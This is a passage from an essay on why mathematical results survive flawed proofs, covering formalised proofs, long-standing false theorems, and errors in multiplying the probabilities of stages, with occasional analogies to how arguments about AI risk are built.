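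Some of the descriptions are also misleading. 虎嗅网 describes the 34 as major logical deviations, and Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, similarly calls them substantial. But according to 机器之心, they include some typos and missing conditions as well as problems that needed new arguments. Quanta Magazine describes the 96 as minor and correctable, which is too mild if they include Walter's mistake, because his proof could not stand as written.

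These counts are harder to turn into an error rate. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 715 papers and books, and 47 out of 715 is about 7%. But the agents' initial plan took its statements from only 139 works, and if all 47 papers are among those, the rate is about a third. Either way, the count probably misses some errors, because Lean requires only one valid proof of each result, and an agent that found an easier proof had no reason to examine the published one. The count also mixes small errors with serious ones, so it does little to narrow the estimate that a tenth to a third of proofs are seriously flawed.

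A mathematician who judged the classification theorem by the chance that its proof had no errors would have wrongly rejected it with overwhelming confidence. Ninety-six errors in 15,000 pages is about one every 156 pages. If a page has ten steps (a guess), more than 99.9% of the steps were right. Even so, if errors were independent, multiplying the chances for each step gives about a 1 in 10⁴² chance that all 150,000 would hold. Aschbacher reportedly said that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes.

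### Fermat and Goldbach

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof that Andrew Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Buzzard's project to formalise a more modern proof found holes in some old mathematics, according to the abstract of his talk *Formalizing Fermat* (2025). One hole was in the foundations of crystalline cohomology, a theory that number theorists have used since the 1970s, where a basic lemma had a faulty proof. Other mathematicians soon pointed to a different proof that worked. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised a complete proof of the theorem, which took about eleven days according to the company's *Formalizing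 Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Buzzard compiled the 13.4 million lines and confirmed the result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and that the formalisation tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. Some intermediate results differed in scope or wording, but none of the differences established an error in the mathematics.

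The ternary Goldbach conjecture states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved it in 1937 for all sufficiently large odd numbers, and computers have confirmed it for every odd number up to about 8.8 × 10³⁰. Harald Helfgott, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a full proof in 2013. He believed he had fixed some problems in it, but by then it was more than 500 pages long and few people could confirm it. Few mathematicians doubted the conjecture, but there was doubt about whether Helfgott's argument covered all the numbers between the computer checks and Vinogradov's result. According to Quanta Magazine, a formal proof existed by 10 November 2026.

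Formal checking confirmed all three theorems, but they aren't a representative sample of mathematics. People choose to formalise famous theorems that experts already believe, and some results that experts relied on for years have turned out to be false.

### Why the theorems survived

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* sums up its anecdotes with the line "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". The first half is too strong, at least if "wrong" means seriously flawed, but the second half fits the evidence. This pattern is unusual. When psychologists repeated flawed studies with better methods, they typically found much smaller effects, or effects in the opposite direction, so the bad methods had produced bad results. Something must protect mathematical conclusions from the mistakes in their proofs.

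Part of the protection comes from examples. A mathematician who thinks that all groups of some kind have a property can check a few dozen of them, and a false claim will often fail on one. Group theorists kept finding new sporadic groups after 1965, and when the discoveries stopped, that was some evidence that none were left. It wasn't conclusive, because an enormous group might never have turned up in anybody's calculations.

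Mathematicians also often have several proofs of the same result. By 2026, a group of authors had spent decades on a "second-generation" proof that covered much of the classification. Axiom considered borrowing from it when Walter's argument failed, but that would have brought in too much new material. Isaac Newton gave two proofs of the same result in probability, one by listing the cases and the other more abstract. The abstract proof was completely wrong, and readers missed this for more than 250 years, but the result still held because the list of cases was right.

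If a theorem is false, people who use it may eventually run into a contradiction. When Buzzard's colleagues found the hole in crystalline cohomology, he expected it to be repaired, because so many people had used the theory since the 1970s that someone would probably have noticed a real problem. The mathematician Vaughan Jones compared theorems to computer programs. He wrote that programmers trust a long program because it keeps giving consistent answers, not because they have proved it correct. They thought they had done that twenty times during debugging and were wrong every time. Jones thought a difficult theorem, too, could be trusted only after it had stood the test of time. But use is a weak test if nobody checks the consequences against anything else. A mathematician can cite the classification in a combinatorics paper without ever reaching a case where a missing group would matter.

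The most important protection may be that mathematicians usually have good reason to believe a claim before they prove it. Gilman and Solomon stated the unbalanced group result as a conjecture in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components* (1979), seven years before Walter published his proof. Their reasons for believing it did not depend on his false claim, so those reasons still held when the claim failed.

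How often a flawed proof has a true conclusion depends heavily on how good mathematicians are at choosing claims to prove. Suppose they publish proofs of 100 claims, 95 of which are true, and 30% of the proofs of true claims are flawed. Every proof of a false claim is flawed, so there are about 28 flawed proofs of true claims and 5 of false ones, and about 85% of the flawed proofs have a true conclusion. If only 50 of the claims were true and the mathematicians reasoned just as carefully, there would be 15 flawed proofs of true claims and 50 of false ones, and only 23% of the flawed proofs would have a true conclusion.

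According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, Olga Taussky-Todd corrected nearly every mistake in David Hilbert's collected papers, but there was one paper she couldn't fix. It was an attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that later mathematicians showed the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. Hilbert had no examples to calculate and no feedback from applications, and this time his intuition was wrong. He also expected someone to prove that arithmetic is consistent, but Kurt Gödel showed that no proof of the kind Hilbert wanted was possible. This is one man's record, and the story of the collected papers is secondhand, but it suggests that even a great mathematician's judgment gets worse when there is little to test it on.

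### Networks and modules

Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo's model, which gave such high belief in the four colour theorem, explains how many imperfect steps can lead to near-certainty. Each claim is a point in a network, linked to the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. A reader's confidence moves along the links in both directions, from premises to conclusions (deduction) and from conclusions back to premises (abduction, or inference to the best explanation). The lower the error rate per step, the more strongly confidence in one claim affects confidence in its neighbours.

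When errors are common, this influence is too weak to spread far, and the reader remains unsure of the theorem. Below some error rate, the claims begin to reinforce one another throughout the network, and belief in the theorem jumps to near-certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. In a network as large as the classification, Walter's false claim would be one among thousands, and the claims connected to it would still have plenty of other support. But the model fits false beliefs as well as true ones, so it can't be used to determine whether the mathematicians were justified in their confidence.

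Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, takes up that question in *Reliability of Mathematical Inference*. On the usual view, an ordinary proof is correct if a formal proof of the same theorem could be written from the axioms. But formal proofs are long, and one wrong symbol can ruin them. Avigad asks how people who write informally and often make slips could reliably meet such a strict standard.

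His answer is that mathematicians organise their work so that small mistakes do little harm and large ones are easy to notice. They divide a long proof into modules, each with a clearly stated result that readers can use without remembering its proof. They also collect examples, look for analogies with proofs they already understand, and develop more than one approach to the same problem. A reader who understands the plan of a proof can often repair a faulty line, because the plan shows what the line was meant to achieve.

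The repair of the Unbalanced Group Theorem fits Avigad's account well. The rest of the classification relies only on the theorem's statement, not on Walter's proof, so Axiom could replace the proof inside that module without changing anything built on it. The false lemma in the quasithin books was harder to contain because its statement was wrong, so the team had to find every later argument that had used the equation.

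### Which supports need exact definitions

Modules need exact definitions more than anything else on this list. A later author can safely use a theorem without reading its proof only if the theorem means the same thing in both works. Nie and colleagues found that keeping meanings consistent is difficult even in group theory, where two papers may use one name for different objects or define one object in two ways. They could reconcile the versions by proving the definitions equivalent or adding a conversion between them. No comparable procedure exists for "intelligence" or "control". When the meaning of such a word changes between two chapters of a book on AI, the second chapter may depend on something that the first never established.

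Testing a claim by example also needs definitions sharp enough that everyone agrees on what counts as an example. PSL₂(49) ended the discussion of Walter's claim because nobody could dispute that it belonged to the family, or that PSL₂(7) did not. If somebody claims that highly capable machines tend to seek power, a critic can point to a capable machine that doesn't, and the first person can reply that it isn't capable in the relevant sense. The reply might be correct, but a claim that can always be defended this way gains little support from surviving such tests.

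Several arguments for one conclusion can help even without mathematical definitions, provided they really support the same conclusion. Physicists' arguments for the safety of particle colliders did, with some relying on the theory of black holes and others on stars that astronomers can still see. Verbal arguments can easily seem to support the same conclusion when they don't. For example, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe might include one argument that AI systems will be hard to correct and another that they will cause mass unemployment, but these don't jointly support the claim that AI will cause human extinction.

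Even in subjects with loose definitions, later use can expose mistakes, as long as the mistakes cause failures that people can see. Engineers relied on many rules of thumb before anybody could state them precisely, and they corrected some of the bad ones after bridges fell down. Claims about present-day AI systems can be corrected in the same way, because people use and test those systems all the time. But this method cannot work in time for a claim about a machine that nobody has built, especially if the claim is that the first failure would leave no chance to try again.

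Experts can make good judgments without exact definitions, as doctors and chess players do even when they can't fully explain their decisions. But they need practice on many cases with clear results, and in mathematics exact definitions make the results clear. Anders Sandberg, in a comment quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, suspects that mathematicians' feeling for the truth is limited to their own field. He adds that philosophers seem to have a good sense of what works in philosophy, but he doesn't see the same "nose for truth" in risk assessment, perhaps because the field is messy and draws on so many disciplines. If he is right, the failure of an argument about AI risk should worry its author more than Walter's mistake worried group theorists.

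## False results that experts relied on for years

Walter's false claim was part of a proof of a true theorem, as most serious mistakes in mathematics are, but roughly 6% of recent papers have a seriously false main theorem. A counterexample can settle such a case at once if it is easy to check. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* mentions that Marin Mersenne believed 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime, and that Frank Cole showed in 1903 that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, which anyone can check by multiplying. But some counterexamples take pages of difficult argument, and then a reader has two long arguments to judge instead of one.

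### Kapranov, Voevodsky and the sphere

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a paper claiming to prove that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every homotopy type. The homotopy type of a space is, roughly, what remains of its shape if we ignore stretching and bending. Alexander Grothendieck had proposed describing homotopy types algebraically, using a structure called an ∞-groupoid. It records the points of a space, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. In a strict ∞-groupoid the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly, while in a weak one they hold only up to a further deformation. Strict ones are easier to work with.

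In 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that they cannot even describe the surface of an ordinary ball. Let a and b be two deformations that each begin and end with the path that stays at one point. We can combine them side by side, written a ∘ b, or one after the other, written a · b. Let e be the deformation that does nothing. In a strict groupoid, any four deformations obey the rule

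(a ∘ b) · (c ∘ d) = (a · c) ∘ (b · d).

Putting e in two of the four places gives

a · b = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = a ∘ b,

a · b = (e ∘ a) · (b ∘ e) = (e · b) ∘ (a · e) = b ∘ a.

So in a strict groupoid, a ∘ b and b ∘ a are exactly the same. In a real space they are the same only after a and b move past each other, like two cars swapping places in a car park, and they can pass clockwise or anticlockwise. On the sphere these two ways of passing are different, and a strict groupoid cannot record that difference, which is part of the sphere's homotopy type.

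Simpson said the basic phenomenon was already well known. Brown and Higgins had shown that strict groupoids fail if every path must have an exact inverse. That result did not apply to Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, which required inverses only up to deformation. Simpson wrote the argument to cover their construction too.

### Why Voevodsky took fifteen years to accept it

Voevodsky was sure the theorem was right until the autumn of 2013. In his lecture slides from the following spring, *Univalent Foundations* (2014), he gave two reasons why the error had stood for so long. Simpson had not been able to say where the 1991 proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in his counterexample. Mathematicians also rely heavily on reputation, and by 1998 both authors had strong ones and nobody came forward to challenge them. The two had also considered a similar objection themselves and convinced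 each other that it didn't apply.

A valid counterexample refutes a theorem even if nobody can find the faulty line in the proof. Readers had to decide which paper to believe. Suppose 20% of papers like the 1991 one reach a false conclusion, and 5% of papers like Simpson's do. (These numbers are invented, but the 1991 paper gets the higher rate because it was short on detail, while Simpson's argument built on known results.) Since the two conclusions contradict each other, the odds in Simpson's favor are 0.95 × 0.2 to 0.05 × 0.8, or nearly five to one. A reader who ignored reputations could reasonably have sided with Simpson from the start.

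Other specialists accepted Simpson's result before Voevodsky did. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treats it as proved. Voevodsky says that Simpson's paper had raised enough doubt about the theorem that other researchers did not use it. That limited the damage, but it also meant that nobody had a pressing reason to settle the matter. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) reported that most people seemed to accept Simpson's result but that it was still unclear where the mistake was.

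Hadzihasanovic (2020) located the error in the 1991 paper 29 years after its publication, in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*. In the proof of a lemma, the two authors had written, in a sentence beginning with "Therefore", that a series of elementary moves will always turn one diagram into another. Hadzihasanovic gives an example where no such series exists, and also proves a version of the first half of the 1991 paper, which had been in doubt along with the rest. Voevodsky told Nautilus, in *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, that the two authors had proved the claim in all the difficult cases, but that it was false in the simple case, which they "never bothered to check".

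Another of Voevodsky's mistakes worried him more because it was in a paper that other mathematicians were using. Several groups had studied his "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers" in seminars from 1993 onwards and built on it, but none noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered this in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on the paper and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006.

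Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like other arguments they know to be correct. So we can't tell much about how many people have checked an argument from how many have read and cited it. This applies to well-known books and papers on AI risk too, whichever side they take. Voevodsky responded by starting to work with a proof assistant. He told Nautilus that mathematics was 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification.

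### Roos's theorem and the missing assumption

In 1961, Jan-Erik Roos published a false theorem that lasted much longer. Some endless sequences of groups have a map from each group onto the one before. For example, the first group might record the last digit of a number, the second its last two digits, and so on. We can choose compatible elements from all the groups by picking an element of the first, then an element of the second that maps to it, then an element of the third that maps to that, and so on. There is always an element to pick, because each map covers the whole of the group before it. Mathematicians measure the obstruction to this kind of construction with a quantity called lim¹. For groups, lim¹ vanishes whenever the sequence satisfies the Mittag-Leffler condition, as sequences like this one do.

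Roos's theorem extended this to all abelian categories with exact infinite products. An abelian category is a setting in which much of the algebra of groups still works, though its objects need not have elements. The theorem is easy to believe because mathematicians often prove things about abelian categories by pretending that the objects have elements. A general theorem justifies this method for finite diagrams but not for infinite products, and Roos's theorem is about infinite sequences.

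Neeman's *A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra* refuted the theorem in 2002. Neeman and Deligne described abelian categories with exact infinite products where the obstruction does not vanish, even though every map in the sequence covers the object before it. Roos and Ofer Gabber later proved that the theorem holds if the category also has infinite sums and a generator. A generator is a single object that can be used to tell any two different maps apart, so it partly makes up for the lack of elements.

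Homological algebra survived the error because the repaired theorem holds for most of the categories that mathematicians use every day. These categories, which include groups, modules and sheaves, have infinite sums and a generator, so an author who had applied the theorem to one of them could usually fix the paper by adding the assumption.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although they knew it was unproved. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn)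 steps. A stronger version, SETH, is roughly that no algorithm does much better than trying every assignment if the conditions can be longer.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that refutes both versions. Apart from a factor that matters much less, its running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where O hides a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the Lean statement says what it should. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude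 model and also formalised in Lean.

Trust in the hypothesis had been high but not absolute. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow made the same judgment about SETH and another assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in either, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. He was right about the near future, but by the end of October 2026, SETH had been disproved and AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports.

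The main evidence for the hypothesis was that people had failed to find a much faster algorithm. The best known one took about 1.307ⁿ steps, and improvements since 2005 had changed only the fourth decimal place or later ones. This slow progress looked like a barrier. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, a survey from January 2026, calls SETH "well-accepted", but also says that researchers had once believed nobody could improve on brute force for several other classic problems, and that later progress had undermined or even disproved this belief.

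Failing to find an algorithm is weak evidence about algorithms nobody has thought of. In 2025 a journal published a supposed proof that SAT, the general form of the puzzle, requires nearly exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, objected that the proof makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. According to Aaronson, the editor-in-chief refused to retract the paper.

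### Many arguments with one premise

Researchers had proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then problem X is hard". These theorems are still valid, but because the hypothesis has been refuted, they no longer give any reason to think that X is hard.

Problems that SETH implied were hard may still be hard. In the orthogonal vectors problem, we have n lists of zeros and ones and want to find two that never have a one in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and SETH implied that no method could do substantially better when the lists are long enough. Without SETH, the question is open again. The new algorithm doesn't make Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem easier, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

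But the new algorithm disproves one well-known hardness claim. The hypothesis implied that finding the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest set of points that are all linked to one another, takes exponential time in the number of points, n. We can write this problem as a 3-SAT puzzle whose number of variables is only a fixed multiple of n, even with the extra variables needed to count the chosen points, so the new algorithm solves it in less than exponential time.

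Suppose a hundred theorems each have a 99% chance of being correctly proved, and all depend on a premise that is 90% likely to be true. Each theorem then has about an 89% chance of supporting its conclusion, but there is a 10% chance that all hundred fail together because the premise is false. Proving another hundred theorems from the same premise, however carefully, would not reduce that 10% chance. A reader who treated the theorems as independent would expect about eleven to fail and would think it practically impossible for all hundred to fail.

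The theorems did make the premise testable, because a fast algorithm for any of the "hard" problems would have refuted it. Many people worked on those problems for years without finding one. This was some evidence for the premise, but less than the number of problems suggests, because the same community was working on them with similar techniques.

Arguments about AI can share a premise in the same way. Somebody might list ten ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, all of which assume that the system will pursue long-term goals consistently. Somebody else might give separate reassurances about jobs, weapons and human extinction, all of which assume that AI progress will soon stall. In both cases, the number of arguments is only weak evidence for the shared premise.

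### Errors in places nobody looked

| | Kapranov and Voevodsky | Roos | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until refuted | 7 years, and 15 more until Voevodsky accepted it | 41 years | 27 years |
| Who refuted it | Simpson | Neeman, with Deligne | AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What depended on it | Little, because others avoided it | Later work in algebra, mostly repairable | A large body of conditional theorems |
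| Warning signs | A similar known failure, and a proof short on detail | A familiar argument about elements, extended to objects without them | No proof, and similar beliefs had already failed |

Roos's theorem lasted longest, even though people were using it and use might be expected to expose mistakes. They mostly used it in categories with a generator, where it is true, so their work could not have exposed the error. Kapranov and Voevodsky likewise concentrated on the difficult cases and missed the simple one.

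The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods used in practical SAT solvers. Decades of experience with real puzzles therefore could not have shown that the hypothesis was false.

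## Nate Silver's six stages for Donald Trump: how multiplying steps can mislead

The claim that a future event is unlikely can't be refuted by a single counterexample, as Roos's theorem was. People often argue for such claims by listing the steps that would have to happen first, giving each a probability and multiplying. The best-known case of this going wrong is Nate Silver's six-stage argument about Donald Trump.

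In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article on the "six stages of doom" awaiting Donald Trump, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination. Candidates collect delegates in months of state contests, and the delegates choose the nominee at a summer convention. Silver's stages, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them, were "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one, so the chance of surviving all six was at most

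0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%,

or roughly 2%. Trump survived all six. He became the presumptive nominee by winning the Indiana primary on 3 May 2016.

According to Morris's *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (2016), Silver later explained that he had no statistical model and that the six numbers he multiplied to get 2% were his "subjective odds" expressed as percentages. He thought the modern nomination process, which dates only from 1972, had too little history to build a model on. On the Media's *FiveThirtyEight vs. the Data Detractors* (2016) quotes a newspaper columnist who blamed polling data for the 2% figure, although the polls had Trump in the lead.

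### Judging a forecast by one result

Events with a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty, so Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. Silver made this point in a review of his mistakes, but he also conceded that his early forecasts were overconfident. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* summarises the review.

One result can still help us choose between forecasts. Somebody who gave Trump a 15% chance had put 7.5 times as much probability on what happened as somebody who gave him 2%. A reader who had thought the 2% figure four times as likely to be right as the 15% figure should now think the 15% figure nearly twice as likely to be right as the 2% figure. But the result counts against the 2% figure however Silver arrived at it, since a pundit who had guessed 2% without listing any stages would have done equally badly.

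Silver later said, as quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. One way to get such a figure is to use the record of the six to eight earlier candidates he considered comparable, all of whom had lost. If we start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely and then see n candidates fail, the next one's chance of success is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight.

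In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Sam Wang (2016), who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, thought the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost. He also thought the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time and Silver had gone beyond them. But in *Did data journalism lose* he says only that people could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, so a sceptic in August had some excuse.

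During the previous Republican race, Silver had criticised experts for dismissing a candidate called Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. He said that he "over-learned" the lesson of that one case when Trump ran.

A better test of the six stages came partway through the race. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and Silver's numbers implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the other two. Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at about 75%. Trump may well have been a long shot in August, but by March he had won most of the early contests, and the traders did not think he still had only a 50% chance of passing each remaining stage. He went on to win the nomination.

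### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used this gap to describe a general mistake. Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had long objected to people who make an event look improbable by dividing it into stages. He thinks they usually go wrong in three ways.

The most important error is a failure to update. The chain rule requires the probability of each stage given that all the earlier ones went well. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver estimated how Trump would do at collecting delegates the next spring, he was still picturing the candidate he believed in that August, whose support would soon fade and who would never have got that far.

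If we keep 50% for the first stage and raise each of the other five to 88%, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.88⁵, or about 26%, which is seventeen times the original figure.

Quite ordinary beliefs can lead a forecaster to raise the coin flips to 88%. Imagine a forecaster who thinks Trump's support is equally likely to be solid or a fad. A candidate with solid support has a 90% chance of passing any given stage, and a fad candidate has a 10% chance. Before the first stage, the forecaster gives Trump a 50% chance of passing any particular stage, the average of 90% and 10%. But if Trump passes the first stage, the odds that his support is solid rise to nine to one, and his chance of passing the second rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Each further success makes a fad less likely and so raises his chance of passing the next stage.

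| Stage | Coin flips: chance of passing | Coin flips: chance of getting this far | Solid or fad: chance of passing, given earlier stages | Solid or fad: chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 25% | 82% | 41% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 12.5% | 89% | 37% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 6.3% | 90% | 33% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 3.1% | 90% | 30% |
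| Endgame | 50% | 1.6% | 90% | 27% |

This forecaster could honestly write down 50% six times, multiply, and announce 1.6%, although their own beliefs imply 27%.

The same example shows that a low forecast can be reasonable. If the forecaster had started with only a 10% chance that Trump's support was solid, the total would be about 5%. After four successes, they would be almost certain it was solid and would give him about 81% for the last two stages. A forecaster could therefore consistently give him 5% in August and around 80% in March. Yudkowsky and Arbital both allow that a low figure in August may have been sensible, and object only to the 50% chances given to the final stages.

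Silver did update somewhat. In December he was still writing that Trump's hardest hurdles were to come, according to an earlier Business Insider article, but by early January he gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance. Four stages still lay ahead, and a 50% chance of passing each would have given about 6%.

People can know the rule about conditional probabilities and still misapply it. Yudkowsky points out that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. A forecaster can sincerely suppose that Trump has won the early states and still picture roughly the same weak candidate.

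The second problem is that people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. To match the market in March, somebody would have had to say something like 90% for collecting the delegates and 80% for winning the convention. Those numbers seem rash to anyone who has read that events people call 90% likely tend to happen less often than that. But if an event really has an 80% chance, its stages must average 96% when there are six of them and 98% when there are twelve. A cautious person who never goes above 90% will get at most 53% with six stages and 28% with twelve, so someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

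The third problem is treating an optional stage as required. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so he had almost nothing to overcome in the sixth. A candidate who falls short of a majority may also still win at the convention. Suppose that in March Trump had a 70% chance of winning a majority, which would settle the nomination, and a 20% chance of being nominated if he fell short. His total chance would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76%. Yudkowsky did not think this problem was critical in Silver's case, but it accounts for some of the gap, since Silver's sixth stage alone halved the forecast.

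### Is it a fallacy?

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, argues that the multiplication rule is a theorem, so a bad product means that someone put in a bad number or counted a stage that the event didn't require. He is plainly right, although the word "fallacy" suggests that multiplying is itself the mistake. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is compatible with this argument, since his three problems all concern the inputs.

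Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else use it. His other example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman multiplied probabilities to get a low chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. He had left out alternative routes because he thought only one route was likely. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having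 seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

The person who reposted Yudkowsky's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum uses Kaufman's cryonics estimate to show how hard it is to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a patient would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large, successful industry. Somebody would then also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, so nearly all of the later risks should shrink. Kaufman would have had to adjust each of his roughly 30 probabilities for everything that had already gone right.

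Kaufman defends the method by pointing to its routine use in business. To predict how many website visitors will become customers, a company estimates how many will click, how many of those will sign up and how many of those will pay. Kaufman says these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. He doesn't mention that the company measures each rate on people who have already passed the earlier steps, so each rate is automatically conditional on those steps. Silver had no such data for the late stages of a Trump campaign, and nobody has it for superintelligent machines.

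Kaufman is right that two examples can't show whether multiplying stages helps or hurts in general. Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't justify a total ban on the method, and a ban would rule out good uses of it. His description of how the inputs go wrong is much more convincing, because we can check it with arithmetic.

The same mistakes can also produce an alarming answer. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years with superintelligence. This person considers each year separately and, knowing nothing special about 2093, decides that a 99% chance of surviving it sounds reasonable. But 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%, which implies a 63% chance of extinction that they have given no reason to expect. A civilisation that had lived with superintelligence for decades would probably have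 a much better than 99% chance of surviving each further year.

### Detailed stories and lists of hurdles

Psychologists have found that people who don't multiply also make mistakes, often in the opposite direction. Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a combination of several. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports that people judged the probability of the combination to be too close to that of its parts. They overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, seven draws that each have a 90% chance of success feel like a good bet, but the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%.

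Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that adding detail can make a story seem more probable, even though every added detail is another thing that has to be true. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their answers averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. Their answers averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

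Misreading the question does not fully explain these people's answers. In another experiment, students bet on which sequence of colours would turn up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green at the front, so whenever the longer one appeared, the shorter one did too. Even with real money at stake, 65% chose the longer one, probably because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

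Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether practice helps people estimate combined probabilities. Students watched a computer draw marbles from coloured boxes, then estimated the chance of particular draws. On average, their estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for one marble from one box, but 18 points too high for a combination of two marbles from two boxes. After twice as much practice, their estimates for combinations were still 17 points too high. Most students seemed to be averaging the two probabilities, with extra weight on the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If the chances are 50% and 80%, and the lower one gets four fifths of the weight, the average is 56%, but the right answer is 40%. Students did better in a second experiment, when they had memory aids showing the separate probabilities.

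All this favors writing the steps down and multiplying them, but dividing up a question also changes people's answers. Tversky and Derek Koehler argue in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People tend to think "a car crash, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" is more likely than "an accident", although the meaning is the same. Listing the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

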